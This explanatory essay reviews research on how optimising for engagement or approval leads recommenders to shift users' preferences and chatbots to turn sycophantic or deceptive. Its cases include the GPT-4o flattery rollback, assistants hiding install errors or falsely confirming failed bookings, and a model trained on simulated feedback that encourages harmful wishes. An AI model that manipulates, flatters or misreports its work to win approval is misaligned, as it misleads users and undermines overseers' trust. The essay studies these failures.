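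Recommenders have traditionally optimised for immediate engagement. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) describe a growing trend towards optimising for long-term engagement, usually with reinforcement learning, including notable work at YouTube and Meta.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated what such a system might learn. Their recommender chose 30 articles for each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking either of the others. Each article from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click their own side's articles, up to a limit of 75%. The researchers based this loosely on evidence that exposure to opposing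 views sometimes polarises people.

The recommender learnt a three-stage strategy. It used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify which side the user was on. In the second quarter it mostly recommended content from the opposing side, although few users clicked. For the rest of the session it recommended content from the user's own side, which now drew more clicks. It left the centrist user's tastes alone because its recommendations couldn't usefully change them.

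A crude alternative earned about the same reward by recommending at random for the first third of the session and then sticking with whatever had worked best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because repeated training runs still ended in the polarising strategy. The result also suggests that, in this simulation at least, a developer could have given up the polarising strategy and lost little reward.

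### Incentives that training reveals

Krueger and colleagues show why rewarding only immediate engagement may not be enough to avoid all this. They call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would raise performance, and *hidden* if the system learns as though the incentive weren't there. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even if the stated objective stays the same.

They demonstrated this with a simple game. In each round, a learner can give up half a point to gain a full point in the next round. A learner that always does this averages half a point more per round than one that never does. But the researchers set the learners to maximise only the current round's reward, so they should never have made this trade, and with ordinary training they almost never did.

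Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, a common way of tuning AI systems that trains many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. In large populations, the learners now often chose the action that lowered their score in the current round but raised it in the next. Each learner was still adjusting itself to maximise its score in the current round, but those that had chosen this action in the previous round had higher scores when copying took place. Selection therefore favoured an action that the learners' own objective discouraged.

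The effect appeared even when the copying happened after every round, probably because a learner that gives up reward in one round is likely to have done so in the previous round. For a similar reason, one standard algorithm without outer selection learnt to give up reward in three of five runs.

Ordinary product testing could work the same way, although Krueger and colleagues didn't study it. Suppose a company trains several rankers to maximise today's clicks, tries each on a different group of users, and keeps the one that gets the most engagement in the third week. If one ranker happens to favour narrow content, it will score 0.8 a day in that week and the others 0.5. The company will release that ranker, even though its engineers trained it only on immediate clicks.

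The researchers also built a toy news recommender in which showing a story always increased a user's interest in similar stories. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. At equal accuracy, it caused more drift than ordinary training above about 60% accuracy and less below that, so perhaps only fairly capable systems learned to raise their scores by changing users' interests.

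As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that any benefit from changing a copy went to the next learner to arrive there. This worked well in the simple game but not in the news simulation.

### Estimating the shift before release

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues took a different approach in 2022, which was to predict how a recommender would change people before releasing it, and to penalise changes that look risky. A company can't observe preferences directly, but it has records of what it showed each user and what the user chose. The method uses these records in three steps:

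1. The researchers assume a rule that links preferences to choices. If $u$ describes a user's preferences and $x$ an item, the chance of choosing the item rises exponentially with how well the two match.
2. They train a network on past sessions to estimate the user's next preferences. The network never sees the true preferences. It learns to give estimates that, under the assumed rule, make the user's recorded choices likely.
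3. To test a new recommender, they let it offer items to a simulated user, predict the choice, add it to the user's history and repeat. Over many simulated users, this shows where the new recommender would tend to push people's tastes.

They then define *safe shifts*, changes in preference that they trust not to be especially harmful. One is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other is the change that would occur if a recommender chose items at random, which stands in for having no recommender. The safe shifts define a *trust region*. A shift outside it may be good, but no one has judged it safe.

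The researchers measure how far a recommender strays from a safe shift by how much less its chosen items would have appealed to the user if the user had followed the safe path. During training, they score each chosen item by the user's current, initial and "natural" preferences (those under random recommendations), and add the scores with equal weight. The table shows the results for 1,000 simulated sessions, with the same choices scored by different preferences in each column.

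| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short horizon, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but by steering users into one region of preference space. Judged by their original tastes, what they chose there had slightly negative value. With the penalty, users stayed much closer to both safe paths.

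Engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight but few companies would. It was only about 8% lower than with the short-horizon system without a penalty, which is the fairer comparison for a company that still uses short-horizon rankers. The penalised system's high scores in the last two columns are unsurprising, since the researchers trained it to raise them. The method still worked when the network had to estimate preferences, and this is better evidence for it. The estimates made the unpenalised recommender look better than it was, but the penalised one still ranked well ahead.

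This kind of penalty discourages a shift but doesn't rule it out. If both safe paths in the two-option example leave the user's tastes unchanged, narrow content stays worth 0.4 a day by those standards. With equal weights, mixed content scores $3 \times 50 = 150$ over 100 days, while narrow content scores $76 + 40 + 40 = 156$ and still wins. Mixed content would win only if the two safe standards had a combined weight above 2.6 instead of 2.

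Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose removing the incentive altogether. They would train the system as if the user's preferences followed their default course whatever the system did. Narrow content would then count as 0.4 a day throughout and lose 40 to 50. The system could still change people's tastes as a side effect, but it would gain nothing from doing so. This is safe only if influence the system isn't aiming for seldom does harm, which Farquhar and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to prove. Experiments alone also can't identify the default course over many steps, so calculating it requires a model of the user.

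### Whose preferences should count?

These remedies depend on choosing the right preferences for judging a recommendation. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared eight possible objectives in 2024 and found problems with all of them. In one of their examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if a system shows him some, he will start to believe them and want more. The first showing is worth −100 to him, and each later one is worth 100.

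If the system judges each moment by Bob's preferences at the time, it will convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead. Judging by his *later* preferences is even worse, because Bob will approve of the conversion once it has happened, so converting him raises the score immediately. The case for using later preferences is that hindsight is often better informed. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF resembles judging by later preferences, since raters judge a response after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

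Using Bob's *earlier* preferences as the standard protects him if he starts out as a sceptic. If he is already a believer, the system will keep him one, and draw him back if he starts to doubt. Such a system can prevent people from growing up.

The third possibility is to judge by the preferences Bob would have had without the system. This allows for ordinary changes of mind, but it gives a tutor or a therapy chatbot no credit for helping someone change for the better. It can also recommend influence that the person will regret. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. Left alone, he would keep longing to be a poet and never try to become one. Both his earlier preferences and those he would have had without the system imply that it should push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

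Carroll and colleagues' most cautious proposal allows a policy only if every version of the person would like it at least as much as having no system. In Bob's case, the only policy that meets this condition is to do nothing.

People can reach the opposite verdict when the story changes but the numbers stay the same. Suppose the system shows Bob exercise videos, which he dislikes until he gets fit. Many people would then want it to keep showing them. No formula based only on the numbers can therefore separate the two cases. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

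### What counts as manipulation

Newspapers, teachers and friends all change people's tastes, so a definition of manipulation that covered every change in preferences would be too broad to be useful. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) find four ideas in existing definitions: the system has an incentive to influence the person, it acts with something like intent, the influence is covert, or the influence does harm.

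Many writers on manipulation give most weight to covertness. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (October 2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. This definition separates manipulation from open persuasion, but it fits recommenders awkwardly. Hardly anyone understands how a feed chooses its posts, so almost all of its influence, good or bad, is covert in some sense. On the other hand, a user may know that an app is designed to hold their attention and still be unable to stop using it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a useful but fallible proxy for manipulation.

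Intent is meant to exclude accidents. Carroll, Chan and colleagues say a system has intent if we can understand its behaviour as planning for how an action affects some objective, which doesn't imply that it has a mind. By that standard, Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender fairly clearly had intent, since it gave up clicks early to gain more later. It would be much harder to tell a plan from a side effect in a large commercial system.

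Harm requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened, so the choice of baseline matters here too. A news recommender that keeps someone well informed will move their beliefs a long way from where they started, and few people would call that harm. Of the three baselines, the shift that would have happened anyway seems the most useful for detecting a recommender's influence, but it can't show whether that influence was bad. The person's earlier and later views are both evidence on that question, and a conflict between them is a good reason for a human to look more closely.

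Developers can check whether a system would score higher by changing its users, and remove that incentive where they can, without first settling the definition.

### Simulated users and real ones

All the demonstrations above of systems learning to change their users for reward used simulated users. The researchers chose how those users' tastes would respond, and the 2022 study deliberately used a setting where a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to change users. The simulations show what training can produce if people respond as the researchers assumed. They don't show that people do, or that any commercial recommender has learnt to exploit such responses. The field experiments on feeds found that ranking can change some attitudes, but not that a ranker had learnt to change them because doing so raised its score.

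A live experiment comes closer. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a major short-video platform's attempt to get users to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted videos of celebrities urging viewers to sleep, but only for a randomly chosen group of users. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and overall use rose by 2.18%. Use remained higher for several weeks after the boost ended.

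Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. Clicks from the campaign corrected the error, and the software kept recommending similar videos. If this explanation is right, those users already had the taste before the campaign. The experiment is therefore good evidence that briefly changing what people see can alter later recommendations through the data it generates, but it didn't test whether creating new tastes raises a recommender's score.

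Clicks alone can't easily separate the two explanations, because a user who always liked celebrities and one who has just learnt to like them will both click more. A better test would randomly assign each person to a ranker with a short or long horizon for several months, then offer both groups the same random selection of items and compare what they choose. If the long-horizon group had developed narrower or more predictable tastes, the two groups' choices should differ even with the rankers switched off.

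Large platforms could run such a test. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) analyses a 60-day experiment in 2025 in which Netflix withheld recommender updates from some of 8.56 million subscribers. The aim, though, was to study how concentrated viewing became. Outside researchers need a company's permission to run such experiments, and Carroll and colleagues noted in 2023 that companies rarely give it, since the results could damage their reputations.

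## How training on approval rewards agreement

The simulated recommenders raised their scores by changing what people wanted, which took many steps. A chatbot trained on people's approval may raise its score in a single reply by agreeing with what the user already thinks. A user might ask whether muscle turns into fat when you stop exercising, and say they think it does. A "yes" may earn a thumbs-up where a correction would not. How much training rewards the "yes" depends on what the people giving feedback prefer and how strongly the developer optimises for their approval.

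### From choices to rewards

The formula in the background section that turns rewards into predicted choices is the *Bradley–Terry model*, named after the two researchers who published it in 1952. It also works in reverse. If raters choose response $y_1$ over response $y_2$ with probability $P$, then

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \log \frac{P}{1-P}$$

A 62% chance corresponds to a score difference of about 0.5, and a 90% chance to about 2.2. Only differences matter, so adding 10 points to every response's score would not change these chances.

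Raters often judge a pair of responses only once, so there is no percentage to put into the formula. Training instead adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each choice raises the reward of the preferred response relative to the other one, and the adjustment is largest where the reward model had predicted the opposite. The recorded choices don't include the raters' reasons, so if preferred responses agree with the user more often than rejected ones do, the reward model can learn to give agreement itself a higher score.

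Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that agreement can win most comparisons with correction and still earn a lower average reward. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses each beat a correction 60% of the time, which makes their reward 0.41 higher than the correction's. The tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time, which makes its reward 4.6 lower. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons but earns about 0.09 less than correction on average.

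### When optimisation increases agreement

Shapira and colleagues then ask how a policy changes once a developer optimises it for such a reward. They take a prompt in which the user signals a false belief, and let $A(y)$ be 1 if response $y$ endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. With a KL penalty, the ideal result of RLHF is

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original policy and $\beta$ is the strength of optimisation, which goes up as the developer makes the penalty smaller. Each response gets a weight of $e^{\beta r}$, so responses with high rewards become more common. $Z$ is the average weight under the original policy, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The change in the rate of agreement is then

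$$E_{\pi_\beta}[A] - E_{\pi_0}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(A,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, so training makes a model more sycophantic exactly when, among the responses it already gives, the agreeing ones tend to have larger weights. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-N sampling.

For example, if agreement earns a reward of 1, correction earns 0.5, and the optimisation strength is 2, the weights are $e^2 = 7.39$ for agreement and $e^1 = 2.72$ for correction. If the original model agrees 40% of the time, the average weight is $0.4 \times 7.39 + 0.6 \times 2.72 = 4.59$. Because each response either agrees or corrects, the covariance is the product of the two shares and the difference between the weights, or $0.4 \times 0.6 \times 4.67 = 1.12$. Agreement therefore rises by $1.12 / 4.59 = 0.244$,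 from 40% to about 64%.

If the original model agrees 1% of the time, the covariance is $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 4.67 = 0.046$ and the average weight is 2.77, so agreement rises to only about 2.7%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user thinks, is largely unaffected.

That protection holds only when optimisation is moderate. In both cases, training at a strength of 2 multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{2 \times 0.5}$, or 2.72. At a strength of 10, it would multiply them by 148, and the model that initially agreed 1% of the time would agree 60% of the time.

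Weak optimisation increases agreement if agreeing responses have the higher average reward. Under strong optimisation, a few responses with extreme rewards can matter more than the average. Suppose agreement always earns 1, while correction usually earns 0 but earns 3 in one case out of 20. A model that starts at 40% agreement rises to 48% at an optimisation strength of 1, but falls to 19% at a strength of 2 because it increasingly favours the rare corrections that earn 3. Conversely, a few very flattering responses with very high rewards could make a model sycophantic even if raters prefer corrections on average.

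Shapira and colleagues tested how often three open reward models, with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, favour agreement. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts. The responses that agreed with the user scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions.

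The researchers then applied best-of-N sampling to another model's answers. Choosing from more responses made the selected answer more sycophantic on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. An open model also agreed with users' mistakes more often after RLHF than before.

The theorem is exact, but the 30–40% is a rough estimate. The researchers got the two kinds of response by giving the model opposite instructions, which may also have changed its tone, so some of the difference in reward could be due to an encouraging style rather than agreement. At least one question, about the model's favourite colour, contained no false belief to correct. Commercial reward models are often much larger, and nobody outside the companies can run the same test on them.

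### Do raters prefer agreement?

Optimisation amplifies a bias already in the reward, but researchers still disagree about where that bias comes from. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that it comes from human raters. Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes prefer a convincingly written response that agrees with them to a correct one. In Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset of human choices, raters tended to favour responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. When the researchers optimised more strongly against a preference model for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased.

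Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) think this account is too broad. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, they point out that researchers often measure sycophancy as agreement with the user, but agreeing with a true claim is correct. They used a language model to label the claims in three datasets of human choices as valid, invalid, contested and so on, and to score each response from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. The table compares the responses people preferred with the ones they passed over.

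| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less | Gap in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

People preferred the more agreeable response only slightly more often, and often with good reason. For valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in the first two datasets. In all three datasets, the responses raters preferred were also less likely to challenge a user inappropriately.

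Results for false claims differ between datasets. When users made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report results for any group with more than 100 comparisons. If half the comparisons in a group of about that size were ties, the margin of error would be about 13 points. The Arena figure is therefore clearly above zero, but its exact size may be uncertain. When Arena users made a false claim but seemed open to criticism, the gap was −3.5 points, so even Arena voters didn't always reward agreement.

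One possible reason for the difference is who does the rating. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training is more likely to produce sycophancy if the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, because people who believe a false claim tend to prefer a response that agrees with it. Arena voters judge answers to their own prompts, and the 23.4 points fit the conjecture. But the datasets also differ in subjects, models, raters and instructions. A proper test would give the same pairs of responses to the people who wrote the prompts and to strangers.

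The Meta study has two weaknesses. Its automatic grader matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 responses, but in all 24 disagreements the grader called the model's agreement inappropriate and the human majority did not. The grader may therefore have counted some harmless agreement as sycophancy. Three of the researchers also helped build Community Alignment, the dataset that did best, so an outside replication would be useful, although two other graders gave the same ranking at the bottom of the table.

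### Can a weak preference have a large effect?

Sharma and colleagues' findings and Meta's would be compatible if optimisation turned a slight preference into a large change in behaviour. We can estimate this effect by combining Meta's data with Shapira and colleagues' formula. The most relevant comparisons are those in which exactly one of the two responses agreed inappropriately. In Chatbot Arena, that was the preferred response in 10.9% of all pairs and the rejected response in 8.8%. The response that agreed inappropriately was therefore preferred in about 55% of these comparisons, which implies a reward gap of $\log(10.9/8.8) = 0.21$.

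The table does the same for each dataset and shows what would happen to a model that began at 40% inappropriate agreement if the responses differed in no other way.

| Dataset | Contests won by inappropriate agreement | Implied reward gap | Rate at strength 2 | Rate at strength 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HH-RLHF | 58% | 0.32 | 56% | 94% |
| Chatbot Arena | 55% | 0.21 | 51% | 85% |
| Community Alignment | 50% | 0.02 | 41% | 44% |

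In the first two datasets, a preference that most people would call weak is enough to produce a very sycophantic model under strong optimisation. The model would not have to change much overall, since a shift from 40% to 94% in this one respect needs a KL divergence of only about 0.7, compared with about 3.6 for choosing the best of 100 responses. Training on Community Alignment would do little harm even at a strength of 10, so how a company collects its data matters a good deal.

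The calculation shows that the two accounts can both be right, not that they are. Responses that agreed inappropriately may have won because they were also clearer or kinder, and a good reward model could learn to reward the clarity without the agreement. Conversely, if raters reward agreement mostly when the user is right, a crude reward model may learn to reward it even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility, but they didn't train any models on the three datasets. The obvious next experiment is to train the same model on each dataset, with everything else held constant.

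Raters may also prefer a wrong answer because they can't tell it is wrong. This is a separate problem, since training on their approval can make errors harder to spot.

### Agreement without human raters

Developers increasingly replace human raters with a language model that scores responses against written criteria, called a rubric. This removes the raters' bias but can introduce a similar one through the rubric's wording. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded responses that "validate their views". The social harmony rubric rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong.

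They then trained a small open model, Llama 3.2 3B, for 1,000 steps on rubrics for 20 values. For each value, they trained one version on a rubric that emphasised it and another on a rubric that emphasised its opposite. The versions trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for those trained on the opposites, a gap of 2.95 percentage points. The gap was in the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points.

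The 2.95-point gap is between models trained with opposite rubrics, so it overstates the effect a developer would see from adding one of these values. A model trained with a neutral rubric scored 37.89%, which means that emphasising a value raised inappropriate agreement by only about 2 points on average. The researchers had also picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. When they picked 20 values at random, some raised inappropriate agreement and others lowered it. But the gap grew from 1.66 points at step 500 to 2.95 at step 1,000 and showed no sign of levelling off, so longer training might have widened it further.

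Training for a pleasant manner seems to carry a similar risk. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher report this effect in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026). A company could therefore make its chatbot more sycophantic without using any thumbs-up ratings, if it trained the chatbot to sound warm and didn't check whether its accuracy fell. The effect may not be inevitable, since a friend can be warm and still tell you that you are wrong. Rewarding warmth and correction together might avoid the problem, but a developer would have to measure both.

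A chatbot can also become more agreeable without further training. Many assistants now keep a profile of the user and add it before each question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages containing a doubtful claim, with and without a paragraph describing the fictional sender. The description increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 6.97 points. A description of someone else made little difference, and a long conversation about mathematics and science lowered the rate slightly. Placing that conversation between the profile and the question weakened the profile's effect.

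The rate of inappropriate agreement rose from about 28% to 46% in GPT-4o, but from about 0.2% to 0.5% in Claude 4.6 Opus. The odds more than doubled in both, so much of the difference comes from where each model started, as in the 40% and 1% examples above. Gemini 2.5 Pro started at about 48% and rose by only about 2 points, so the starting rate doesn't explain all the variation. The researchers expect a smaller effect in ordinary use, because the invented users had unusually clear opinions and the messages were written to suit them.

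### OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the clearest case of a company training a popular chatbot on approval and regretting it. Most of the technical detail comes from *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published a week after the release.

OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the responses. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed the model's memory and incorporated fresher data, among other things.

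Before release, the new model did well in OpenAI's automatic evaluations. In A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users, the small number of people who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI says none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. None of the checks required before launch tested for sycophancy. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's impressions, and it went ahead with the release.

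OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began to restore an earlier version, which took about a day. It later said the withdrawn model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

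In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It later gave a fuller explanation: each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI said the thumbs-up data had probably made the sycophancy worse, since users sometimes favour agreeable responses. User memory also seemed to contribute in some cases, although the company had no evidence that it did so generally.

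This explanation fits the covariance formula. Suppose the combined reward favours a correction over flattery by 0.12, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.05. Any one change leaves the correction ahead by 0.07, so an engineer who tested them one at a time would find nothing alarming. All three together put flattery ahead by 0.03, and further optimisation then makes the model more sycophantic instead of less.

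But OpenAI has not published how much weight it gave each training signal, or a comparison with a model trained without the ratings. Its account is good evidence that it trained on approval, since it has no reason to invent an embarrassing fact about its methods. The evidence that the ratings caused the flattery is weaker, and OpenAI itself calls this only likely.

The A/B tests could not have provided an independent check, because they measured thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had trained the model to earn, along with choices between two responses and patterns of use. The testers' vague unease was the only evidence from people judging the model's manner against OpenAI's written principles.

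### What employees told reporters

The *New York Times* later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. The resulting article, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), broadly agrees with OpenAI's account but also reports a commercial motive and a sharper internal warning.

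By April 2025, according to the article, the share of people who returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. Engineers had built many versions of the update and picked a handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that users in the A/B tests preferred a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. As with the hypothetical company in the previous section, choosing HH partly because users returned to it would have applied optimisation pressure even if no engineer had included return visits in the training reward.

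A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told reporters that the team had said HH felt off. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. According to the article, this happened before the release. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, unless the company meant something narrower, such as a formal objection. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the messages.

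After the release, many of ChatGPT's most vocal users complained about the flattery. One jokingly asked about opening a café for soggy cereal and got a reply that the idea had potential. The model had just won its A/B test, but a user may enjoy one flattering answer and then, after seeing the model praise everybody's ideas, learn that the praise means nothing. The people who complained in public may also have had different tastes from those in the test.

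When OpenAI withdrew HH, it restored GG, a version from late March that it described as more balanced. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. If GG was already sycophantic, the signal that OpenAI added in April can't have been the only cause. Earlier training on approval may have contributed, since OpenAI said in its first statement that it regularly uses thumbs-up ratings to teach its models.

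### Usage targets and the end of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and tried to remove GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe GPT-5 as less validating and more likely to push back against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold and protested the removal of GPT-4o. Within days Altman restored the old model for paying customers.

In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees with access to internal messages. He wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a list of goals, including raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, Newsday carried a report that Altman had declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation.

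A target for daily users gives managers a reason to prefer whichever version brings people back, and that preference had already favoured HH. The target doesn't show that OpenAI trained a model to reach it. A company can attract more people with faster answers or fewer errors, and an OpenAI spokeswoman told the *New York Times* that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful. After the April failure, OpenAI promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when the A/B tests looked good. The articles and the company's statements don't show whether it has since rejected a popular version for this reason.

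On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model the previous August because some paying users liked its manner and wanted more time to switch to a newer model for work such as coming up with creative ideas. Outside developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface.

Users protested again. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reports that thousands of messages about the model arrived during a live podcast with Altman, and that some people were trying to recreate it themselves. One user wrote that other models could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o had made them feel it. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose the model each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that this is about 100,000 people, assuming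 100 million daily users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give the number of users as hundreds of millions, which would mean several hundred thousand people still chose GPT-4o.

The protesters were a small group who had sought out the old model, so their views are weak evidence of what most users want. They may also have valued its warmth or its help with writing more than its flattery. OpenAI tried to keep the warmth, and newer models let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot sounds. But the protests complicate a remedy OpenAI proposed in April 2025, which was to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Many of the protesters had used GPT-4o for a long time and were very satisfied with it. Their satisfaction would have counted in the model's favour whether it had served them well or only told them what they wanted to hear.

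## When misleading people raises the score

A system can raise any score that depends on what a person thinks, either by producing a better result or by giving the person a better impression of the same result. Agreeing with the user is a mild way to do the second. A system can also hide a mistake, invent evidence or talk someone out of a request it can't fulfil.

If the task is easy and the person can check the answer, an AI system will usually score higher by doing the task well than by misleading the person. Misleading the person becomes more rewarding as the task gets harder or the checks get weaker.

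### A failed booking that the user cannot see

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a restaurant table. The assistant contacts the booking system and gets an error, but the user sees only the assistant's reply. This is a case of *partial observability*, in which the person giving feedback sees only part of what happened and has to guess the rest. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF does in such cases.

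Let a real booking be worth 10 to the user, an honest report of failure −2, and a false confirmation −20, because the user will arrive to find no table. If the user thinks a confirmation is genuine with probability $b$, its expected value to them is

$$10b - 20(1-b) = 30b - 20$$

A user who is 95% sure that confirmations are genuine will rate the false confirmation at 8.5. It therefore scores 10.5 points more than the honest report, although it is really 18 points worse. Lying scores higher whenever the user is more than 60% sure.

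Lang and colleagues use a similar example about installing software. The evaluator reads a log of what the assistant did, and the assistant can suppress error messages. If the evaluator takes a log without errors as a good sign, training rewards the assistant for hiding errors. In simulations, the trained assistant stopped hiding them when the evaluator's suspicion reached exactly the level they had calculated.

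They also prove a general result. Let $J$ be the average true value of a policy's behaviour and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average value as the evaluator sees it. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates the behaviour, and $E^-$ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-$$

RLHF maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$, so the policy it produces can look better than the truly best policy while actually being worse. When that happens, $E^+ - E^-$ must be larger for the RLHF policy, which means the evaluator overestimates it more or underestimates it less. Lang and colleagues call greater overestimation *deceptive inflation*, and they use *overjustification* for a policy that reduces underestimation while also reducing true value.

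Overjustification is less obviously bad, since it gives the evaluator accurate information. In one example, a successful installation does not show in the log, and a sceptical evaluator suspects that the assistant skipped it. Training then rewards the assistant for printing a long, detailed log that the evaluator would rather not read.

The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator, and it describes the ideal result of training on unlimited comparisons. Within those limits, it holds whatever the evaluator believes. As a possible remedy, Lang and colleagues gave the training algorithm information about what the evaluator can see and believes. In four small simulated cases, standard RLHF never found the best policy. The adjusted version found it three times, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. A developer would rarely know each evaluator's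 beliefs this precisely, and if two outcomes look identical, feedback may never reveal which one the evaluator would prefer.

### Training on simulated thumbs-ups

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) examines what a language model learns from feedback it can game. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's open model, which had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its responses from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They trained the model to respond more like the first group and less like the second, and repeated this until ratings stopped rising.

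They used four settings, with about 128,000 opening prompts in total:

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learnt to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as going back to a drug | Encourage the wish |
| Bookings | Good news, although the booking tool had failed out of sight | Claim success, or cast doubt on the plan |
| Advice on actions | Replies after a risky act that had turned out pleasantly | Play down the risks so that the user acts |
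| Politics | Agreement with the user's views | Endorse the views, however extreme |

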